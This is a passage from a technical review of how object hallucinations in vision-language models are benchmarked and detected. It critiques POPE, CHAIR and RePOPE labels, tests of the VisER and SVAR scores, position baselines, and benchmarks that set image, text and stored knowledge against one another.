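The absent objects can be chosen in three ways. The random version uses any absent objects, the popular version uses those most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph. The last two reflect models' tendency to hallucinate objects that are common or that often appear with the ones shown. In captions by four early VLMs, roughly half of the hallucinated objects in each image were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO. InstructBLIP's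 accuracy fell from 88.7 per cent on the random version to 74.4 per cent on the adversarial one.

POPE is an imperfect test of grounding scores. The prompt already names the object, and the model has not generated any text that could make that object likely. The questions cover objects selected for the benchmark, whereas a caption contains only objects the model mentions. The word to explain is also "Yes" or "No" rather than an object name such as "chair".

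Detectors can perform very differently on captions and on POPE. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, SVAR's AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.75 on captions and 0.37 on POPE. The other four existing methods scored between 0.69 and 0.73 on POPE. Nguyen and colleagues had trained a classifier on the SVAR values, and it should not fall so far below chance on data similar to its training examples, so the low score may have more to do with how the classifier was trained than with attention.

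Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. They tested LLaVA with four wordings of each task. The F1 score on POPE varied from 66.7 to 68.7, while the share of false mentions in captions, which CHAIR measures, varied from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent. But LLaVA answered "Yes" to at least 95 per cent of the questions in their main tests. A model that always answers "Yes" has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 66.7 whatever the wording. Much of POPE's stability may therefore arise because LLaVA hardly distinguished between the questions.

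### When the labels are wrong

POPE takes its answers from the MSCOCO annotations, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people re-examined all 500 photographs and agreed on a label for each question. Among the questions whose official answer was "Yes", 9.3 per cent were mislabelled and 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. Among those whose official answer was "No", 1.7 per cent were mislabelled and 4.3 per cent were ambiguous. Typical errors were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and people in the background whom the annotators had missed.

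Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and compared 17 models on the original and revised benchmarks. The table shows six of these models, with F1 scores averaged over the three versions of POPE.

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE | Rank | F1 on RePOPE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 |
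| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 | 4 | 91.1 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 | 7 | 89.8 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 | 14 | 92.9 | 4 |

The original labels had favoured models that answered "Yes" more readily. Correcting them cut Ovis2-4B's count of missed objects from 206 to 56. InternVL2.5-26B's count fell from 98 to 12, a smaller gain because it had answered "No" for fewer objects. The changes in rank look dramatic partly because the top 13 models were originally within 2.2 points of each other.

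Wrong labels affect detector scores too. *SpecLook* (2026) proposes a score for how reliable a model's answers are and tests it on POPE with two models. When the researchers evaluated the same answers with RePOPE's labels, the AUROC rose from 0.805 to 0.896 for one model and from 0.804 to 0.890 for the other. Of 234 answers that had counted as wrong after a single look at the image, 137 were correct under the new labels and 41 were ambiguous. Removing ambiguous questions also makes the test easier, so corrected labels do not explain the whole increase.

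A change of 0.09 is more than twice VisER's average lead over GLSim in the first group of models. The labels for captions also come from MSCOCO, although human-written captions fill some of the gaps in the annotations. If a model correctly mentions a person who appears in neither source, CHAIR labels the mention as hallucinated, and a good detector loses points for giving it a high score. Such errors could matter a lot, because the hallucinated class is small and includes every real object that the model mentioned but both sources missed.

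### Asking the model to check its own caption

POPE's question format can also be used to detect hallucinations. After a model captions an image, one can ask it whether each object it named is present and flag any object for which it does not answer "Yes". Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared this method with VisER on captions of 3,000 photographs. They kept all 2,495 hallucinated mentions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, drew an equal number of grounded ones at random and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. VisER classified 78.7 per cent of the mentions correctly, compared with 67.8 per cent for the questions, and took 2.36 seconds rather than 3.19.

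Each method's error rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. Questioning LLaVA detected about 39 per cent of the hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the grounded ones, so LLaVA confirmed about three fifths of the objects it had hallucinated. VisER detected 82 per cent of the hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the grounded ones.

Li and colleagues' earlier study of POPE contains a sign of this problem. InstructBLIP answered "Yes" for all 664 objects it had mentioned in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. Li and colleagues present this agreement as evidence that the answers reflect what the model perceives, but it means that a model asked to check its own caption will seldom correct an error.

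VisER's advantage in accuracy depends on the balanced sample. At the same error rates, on the 1,510 grounded and 416 hallucinated mentions from the 500 photographs, the questions would be right about 84 per cent of the time and VisER 77 per cent, while calling every object real would be right 78 per cent of the time. About half of VisER's flags would be false alarms, compared with a quarter of those from the questions.

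A stricter cut-off could reduce VisER's false alarms, but a yes/no answer has no cut-off to adjust. The comparison would be fairer at a cut-off where VisER also flags 3 per cent of the grounded objects. It would then show whether VisER catches more than 39 per cent of the hallucinated ones.

### Beyond a list of 80 objects

These tests don't cover most of the content of a description. CHAIR checks for false objects, so it misses errors in position, number or color, such as a dog on the wrong side of the bench, three people instead of two or a red bus described as blue. The VisER comparison also excludes objects outside the fixed categories and all closed models.

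Newer benchmarks cover some of these gaps. According to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), AMBER has 1,004 images annotated for visible objects, attributes and relations. It also lists absent objects that the scene might lead someone to imagine. These would suit a test of whether a grounding score resists plausible errors. HallusionBench tests reasoning about images, including errors caused by language and by visual illusions.

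Detector research has started to use such data. *UHP Detection* (2026) tests its method on the AMBER and PhD benchmarks, on the grounds that POPE is saturated. Zohrabi and colleagues test their detector on captions by Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and report separate results for questions about attributes and relations. But yes/no questions about objects remain common. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) asks 9,000 of them, covering one present and three absent categories for each Pascal VOC photograph.

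In *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026), a model receives an image and a sentence about it, and has to explain any mismatch and draw a box around the part of the image that reveals it. The test set has 5,606 sentences about 2,569 images, with explanations and boxes by human annotators. The errors include wrong objects, actions, colours, locations, quantities and sizes.

A box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box, measured as in Obj-IoU, reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-5 was correct in 34.1 per cent of cases and Qwen3-VL-30B in 30.8 per cent. At 0.7, GPT-5 was correct in 6.5 per cent and Qwen3-VL-30B in 16.4 per cent. Most of the models the researchers examined typically drew boxes of about the right size, so many of the errors came from putting them in the wrong place. Fine-tuning a model on about 35,000 further sentences raised its accuracy at the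 0.3 threshold from 15.1 to 42.6 per cent.

GPT-5 also scored highest for its explanations, with an average of 70 out of 100, compared with 62 for Qwen3-VL-30B. But GPT-5 was the judge as well, and it may have favoured explanations like its own. GPT-5's score was 78 for wrong objects and 66 for wrong colours, so results for objects may not carry over to other kinds of error.

GAVEL evaluates a model's output about an existing sentence, not a score computed while the sentence is being generated. Its boxes could still help test attribution maps on false statements, where there may be no object to outline. The map would have to come from the model that wrote the sentence. A match between the map and the box would need careful interpretation, because the annotator's box marks where a person can see that the sentence is wrong, which may not be the part of the image that caused the model's error.

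## Does good detection show that the sources were separated?

Hallucination labels record whether a word is true, not what made the model write it. If false objects usually come from the text and true ones from the image, a score that separates the two sources will also detect hallucinations. But so will any other quantity that differs between true and false mentions, such as how late they appear in a caption. A high AUROC is therefore not enough to show that a score separates the sources. Researchers also have to change the image or the text and check that the score responds, or use examples in which they know the source.

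### Three controls on VisER

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested VisER, their two-sided score, by replacing the photograph with a blank image, shuffling its patches, or removing the prefix support from the calculation. The table shows the AUROC in each condition for Visual Evidence (VE), Visual Reliance (VR) and the complete score.

| Condition | VE, 7B | VR, 7B | VisER, 7B | VE, 13B | VR, 13B | VisER, 13B |
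|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.839 | 0.782 | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.838 |
| Blank image | 0.677 | 0.709 | 0.714 | 0.556 | 0.683 | 0.619 |
| Shuffled patches | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.780 | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.749 |
| No prefix support | 0.839 | 0.500 | 0.839 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.800 |

The paper does not state whether the captions stayed the same in all conditions. They probably did, because VisER scores captions that the model has already written, and a model describing a blank image would name different objects.

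On that reading, VisER uses the picture, since replacing it with a blank image lowers AUROC by 0.15 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.22 in the 13B model. Shuffling the patches, which keeps their contents but destroys their arrangement, lowers it less, by about 0.08 or 0.09. But VisER stays above chance even with the blank image, keeping 59 per cent of its original margin over 0.5 in the 7B model and 35 per cent in the 13B model.

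### What a score can learn without the picture

The caption contains information about the photograph because the model wrote it with access to the photograph. If the caption describes a dog leaping on a lawn, the photograph is more likely to contain a frisbee than a toaster. The hidden state of "frisbee" reflects this text even when the image tokens come from a blank picture, so a score above chance is not necessarily an error.

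More surprisingly, Visual Reliance, the half meant to compare the image with the text, loses the least. It keeps about three quarters of its margin over chance in the 7B model and two thirds in the 13B model. This is probably because prefix support in the formula depends only on the caption, so blanking the picture does not change it. Image support can also stay high, since it does not depend on how small the logit-lens probabilities are. If image support were the same for every word, Visual Reliance would rank mentions by their prefix support alone, from lowest to highest. The remaining AUROCs of about 0.7 may therefore come largely from the text.

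AUROC also cannot show whether the scores moved in the right direction. If blanking the image lowered every Visual Reliance score by 0.3, the scores would have responded strongly to its loss, but their ranking and the AUROC would be unchanged. Comparing the average scores before and after blanking would test more directly whether Visual Reliance measures reliance on the image.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on seven older detectors, replacing the photographs with a grey image but keeping the original captions and labels. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, log-probability, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, while Contextual Lens and GLSim ended slightly above it. The two attention scores, SVAR and PAS, hardly changed. This is more damaging for SVAR, which is supposed to measure the image's influence, than for PAS, which measures attention to the generated text. There were exceptions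 in other models, where some scores responded to both the picture and the word's position.

### Why removing the prefix gives exactly 0.5

With prefix support removed, Visual Reliance falls to exactly 0.500 in both models. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues count this as support for their interpretation of it, but the result follows from the formula. Without prefix support, the denominator contains only image support and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

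Visual Reliance = image support / (image support + tiny constant) ≈ 1

A mention with an image support of 0.8 and one with 0.6 both get a value of almost 1. Once the computer rounds the values, all mentions are tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The same would happen if prefix support were random noise, or if image support alone were an excellent detector.

The complete score then equals Visual Evidence times its weight, plus a constant. The constant does not change the ranking, so the AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.800 are those of Visual Evidence alone, which were already known from the tests of VisER's parts.

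Visual Evidence does not change at all in this control, which suggests that the researchers removed the prefix only from the formula, not from the model's input. If the model had processed "frisbee" without the preceding words, the hidden state of "frisbee", and therefore Visual Evidence, would almost certainly have changed. A more informative experiment would replace the prefix in the input with unrelated text and recompute everything. Ranking mentions by image support alone would also show what the comparison with the prefix adds.

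### Position as a detector

Since hallucinated objects tend to come late in captions, Chen and colleagues tested how well position alone detects them. Their baseline counts the tokens before an object's first mention and scores later objects as more likely to be hallucinated. A variant divides this count by the length of the caption. Neither uses the image or the caption's wording. The table compares the AUROCs of both methods with those of the attention scores on the same captions of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs.

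| Model | Position | Position ÷ length | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.847 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.771 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.762 | 0.749 |

Position averaged 0.797 over the six models, slightly more than GLSim's 0.795. Position divided by length beat all seven detectors on both LLaVA-1.5 models. It did worse on the newer models, where SVAR had a clearer lead.

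The VisER comparison includes no position baseline. VisER's AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.838 for the two LLaVA-1.5 models are close to those of position, but the photographs and some details of the labelling differ, so we can't tell from these numbers which is better. Counting tokens in the captions that VisER scored would show which is better and would take almost no work.

A detector can be as accurate as position without relying on it. To test for reliance, Chen and colleagues applied their comparison of deleted and replaced sentences to GLSim and the other detectors. They attributed about 20 per cent of the change in Contextual Lens to position, 93 per cent in SVAR and 98 per cent in PAS. Internal Confidence did not change, as expected.

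They also asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated earlier in its captions, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. The comparison mainly used objects that appeared in both the new and the original captions, so a change in which objects were mentioned doesn't explain the drop. Chen and colleagues suspect that an object's position in the caption normally helps detect hallucinations because models mention large, obvious objects first and harder-to-recognise ones later.

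### How prefix support grows with length

Visual Reliance has its own route to position, because prefix support, the average of the ten highest similarities, tends to rise as a caption grows. To see how much this could matter, suppose that the prefix words have nothing to do with the object and that their similarities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. For a prefix of n tokens, where n is at least ten, the expected average of the ten highest is

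prefix support = 0.5 + 0.2 × [1 − 11 / (2(n + 1))]

The next table holds image support at 0.70.

| Prefix length | Prefix support | Visual Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.600 | 0.538 |
| 20 tokens | 0.648 | 0.519 |
| 40 tokens | 0.673 | 0.510 |
| 80 tokens | 0.686 | 0.505 |

Visual Reliance falls even though neither the image support nor the kind of text has changed. In real captions the effect could be weaker, because repeats of words such as "the" add no new similarities, or stronger, if later sentences stay on the same subject. Even a difference as small as 0.03 could reorder many mentions if their scores are close.

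Averaging fewer tokens should reduce the effect. With only the two most similar tokens, the expected rise between 10 and 80 tokens is 0.024 instead of 0.086. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding Visual Reliance to Visual Evidence raised AUROC by about 0.018 when Visual Reliance used ten tokens and about 0.010 when it used two. The smaller gain is consistent with position contributing, but averaging ten similarities also gives a less noisy estimate of how related the text is.

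### When averages reverse

Position can also create a difference between true and false objects that disappears or reverses when the two are compared at the same point in a caption. Zohrabi and colleagues found this in LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to the image, averaged over layers 5 to 18. Real objects received more attention overall, but at most positions hallucinated objects received as much or more. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. These invented numbers show how it works:

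| Mentions | Attention, early | Attention, late | Share of mentions that are early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.18 | 80% | 0.276 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.224 |

The hallucinated objects get more attention than the real ones in each half of the caption. Their average is still lower because most of them come late, when attention to the image is lower. Repetition has a similar effect. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared. VisER scores only first mentions, which removes the effect of repetition but not of position.

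HaloProbe, their own detector, handles these factors separately. It trains one classifier on examples resampled so that, for any given position and number of repetitions, half the objects are real. Position and repetition then can't predict the answer by themselves, so the classifier has to learn from attention and the model's confidence. A second classifier estimates the chance that an object is real from position and repetition alone. If the two give probabilities f and g, the combined probability is

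p(real) = f × g / [f × g + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

Suppose the internal signals give an object f = 0.6. Early in a caption, where g might be 0.9, the result is 0.93. Later, where g might be 0.5, it is 0.60.

Position and repetition were very useful for correcting captions. When HaloProbe used them to guide the correction of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, an average of 19.4 per cent of the descriptions still contained a false object, compared with 36.1 per cent when Zohrabi and colleagues left those two features out. Someone who only wants to catch errors has good reason to use them, but they become a problem when a researcher takes the resulting accuracy as evidence that a score distinguishes image from text.

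Some detectors do add information beyond position. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores, starting with position and adding the detectors in groups. SVAR and PAS added little, bringing the AUPR to 0.53 with hallucinations as the positive class. Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim raised it to 0.61, Internal Confidence to 0.66, and entropy and log-probability to 0.71. The full combination had an AUROC of 0.89, which is 0.06 above position alone.

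### Some object names are safer than others

An object's name may also predict whether a mention is true. Suppose a model mentions a person 100 times, correctly in 95 cases, and a handbag 100 times, correctly in 50. A detector that gives every "person" a high score and every "handbag" a low one would have an AUROC of 0.78 without using the picture or the rest of the caption. The name's predictive value depends on the share of its mentions that are false rather than the number, because a common object can account for many hallucinations even if its mentions are usually correct.

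VisER could pick up such differences because, unlike ReWEIGH, it has no separate reference level for each word. Words that usually get high logit-lens values therefore have an advantage whatever the picture shows.

Nobody seems to have compared these detectors with a baseline that uses only the object's name. Researchers could easily build one by estimating how often each name is correct in one set of captions, then using that rate as the score for every mention of that name in another set.

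### Giving each source a different answer

Chen and colleagues also sorted LLaVA-1.5-13B's hallucinations roughly by source. They fed the caption back in with a grey image and checked whether the model still predicted the false word. If it did, they classed the hallucination as language-based. On these hallucinations, the detectors that use hidden states or attention beat entropy and log-probability by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPR, but they had no consistent advantage on the rest. This suggests that the newer detectors are better mainly at finding errors that the text can explain. However, the picture may also have supported a word that remains the model's first choice without it, so the classes don't fully separate the two sources.

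A benchmark can make the source of an answer easier to identify by using samples in which the image, the text and the model's stored knowledge support different answers. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng et al., 2026) contains 300 such samples. For example, a picture might show a drone with eight propellers while the question mentions six and ordinary knowledge suggests four. The model chooses from three options, and its choice indicates which source it followed.

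Each sample had to pass two checks before the sources were put in conflict. The model had to answer correctly when the image, the text and ordinary knowledge all agreed, and give the ordinary answer without an image. Between 93.7 and 98.0 per cent of samples passed, depending on the model. Each sample that passed was then used to make two conflict questions, with different images and texts. The table shows which source the answers matched for five of the 11 models tested.

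| Model | Image | Text | Stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

Stored knowledge misled all 11 models more often than the text did. Larger Qwen3-VL models followed misleading text much less, but their reliance on stored knowledge fell less, and unevenly. Distinguishing text from stored knowledge is useful for grounding scores because VisER's prefix support covers only what the model has written, whereas the four propellers come from training.

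Lu and colleagues also divided the probability of each source's option by the total for all three, using the five most likely tokens. This shows how close the decision was. Qwen3.8-27B selected the text's answer only 1.8 per cent of the time but assigned it 5.9 per cent of the probability. Across models, the two measures gave very similar rankings, which is unsurprising because the same output probabilities determine both.

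The ordinary answer is always option A, in both checks and both conflict questions, while the image and text answers swap between B and C. A model that always chose A would therefore pass both checks and appear to rely entirely on stored knowledge. The models clearly do not always choose A, since Gemma-4-31B follows the image four times out of five, but a milder preference for A would inflate the figures in the knowledge column. Rotating all three answers through the three positions would fix this.

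A model may also answer "four" because it can't count eight propellers and, without a clear count from the image, falls back on the usual number. The checks don't rule this out, because they show only that the model can answer questions about an ordinary drone.

### Telling the model which source to follow

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Seeing or Knowing?* by testing separately whether the image tokens contain the unusual detail. They showed three models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, and the models answered almost every question incorrectly. They then trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the models' image tokens, using only ordinary photographs so that it would not learn to draw extra legs. Human annotators found the wrong number of legs in 93.4 per cent of the reconstructions for one model and 97.8 per cent for the other two.

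This is strong evidence that the tokens encode the number of legs. But the reconstructions come from the last layer, too late to affect the answer, so they do not show that the model had the information in a usable form.

The researchers built WhatIfVis to test whether a model can use the source it is told to use. The set contains 3,049 pictures that contradict ordinary knowledge about colour, number, size, weight, place or time. The model gets the same picture and question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. It passes if it ranks the image's answer above the ordinary answer the first time and below it the second time. In a parallel version, a sentence describing the same unusual fact replaces the picture.

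| Six models, before any training on the task | Unusual fact in a picture | Unusual fact in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence when told to | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Ignores the evidence when told to | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Does both for the same example | 14.7% | 43.4% |

These figures also show how often the instruction had no effect. With pictures, the two separate accuracies add up to 114.6 per cent, so the models must have been right under both instructions in at least 14.6 per cent of examples. The actual share is almost exactly that, which means they were hardly ever wrong under both. In the other 85 per cent or so, they were right under only one instruction, because they preferred the same answer whichever source they were told to use. With sentences, this happened in about 57 per cent of examples. Li and colleagues note that a sentence states the unusual fact outright, so the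 sentence version shows what is possible under easier conditions and isn't an equal comparison.

Fine-tuning on one of the five categories raised the average pass rate with pictures from 14.7 to 52.7 per cent. The researchers also found a direction u in the hidden state of the last token that controls the choice of source. They remove the state's component along u and replace it with a fixed amount c:

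new state = h − (h · u) u + c u

One value of c makes the model favour the image and another makes it favour stored knowledge, with no instruction in the prompt. Setting c this way raised the pass rate of the original models to 37.7 per cent, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9 per cent. The method could be a useful test of grounding scores, because the picture and the words stay the same while the source of the answer changes. A score computed only from the image tokens could not change, since the edit affects only the last token. Nobody has yet tested VisER this way.

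All such conflicts are unusual inputs. In ordinary photographs, the image, the text and stored knowledge mostly agree, and much of the difficulty is in dividing credit between sources that support the same word. How a model resolves a conflict may also depend on the task. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) gave six open-weight models an image of one problem and the text of another, then made either the image or the text harder to read. All six models moved away from a degraded image more strongly than from degraded text on charts, but not on arithmetic problems. A score that works on conflicting inputs, such as blue bananas, may therefore not work on ordinary photographs, such as those of kitchens.

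### What a stronger test would look like

The simplest improvement is to match each false mention in ordinary captions, such as a false "fork", with a true mention of the same word at about the same position in another caption, and check which gets the higher score. A detector that relied only on the word or its position would be right half the time. Matching discards many mentions, so the test needs more than the usual 500 photographs. The 3,000 photographs used to compare VisER with yes/no questions produced 2,495 false mentions for LLaVA-1.5-7B. If every false mention had a match and the pairs were independent, an accuracy of 80 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

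Matching shows whether a detector goes beyond these shortcuts, but not whether it identifies the source. For that, researchers could control both the picture and the text before a fixed word:

| Picture | Text before "frisbee" | Available support | What a two-sided score should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the disc | "A dog leaps to catch a" | image and text | high evidence; reliance depends on how the score divides shared credit |
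| with the disc | neutral text of the same length | image | high evidence, high reliance |
| disc erased | "A dog leaps to catch a" | mainly text | low evidence, low reliance |
| disc erased | neutral text of the same length | little from either | low evidence; reliance means little |

The word and its position are the same in all four cases, so neither can explain a difference in the scores. The picture with the frisbee erased still shows a leaping dog, which might suggest a frisbee, so the experiment also needs pictures without the dog. These would show whether a score depends on the frisbee itself or on things that often appear with one.

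The word's probability in each case would show whether the changes had worked. If "frisbee" stays just as likely after the disc is removed from the image, the image was not contributing much and the case has no known source. This check closely resembles the image contrast, so it would favour that score over others.

Researchers would also have to recompute every hidden state after changing the picture. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), the model's dependence on the image varied with whether it had access to the image while processing the question, even though the generated prefix was identical. Old hidden states could therefore carry information from the original picture to the word.

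These comparisons should include a blank-image control and report the scores themselves as well as the AUROC. Researchers should set the layers, weights and cut-offs on one group of models, then test them unchanged on different families, using at least one prompt that changes the order in which objects appear. GLSim's drop in accuracy from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3-VL shows why different families are needed.
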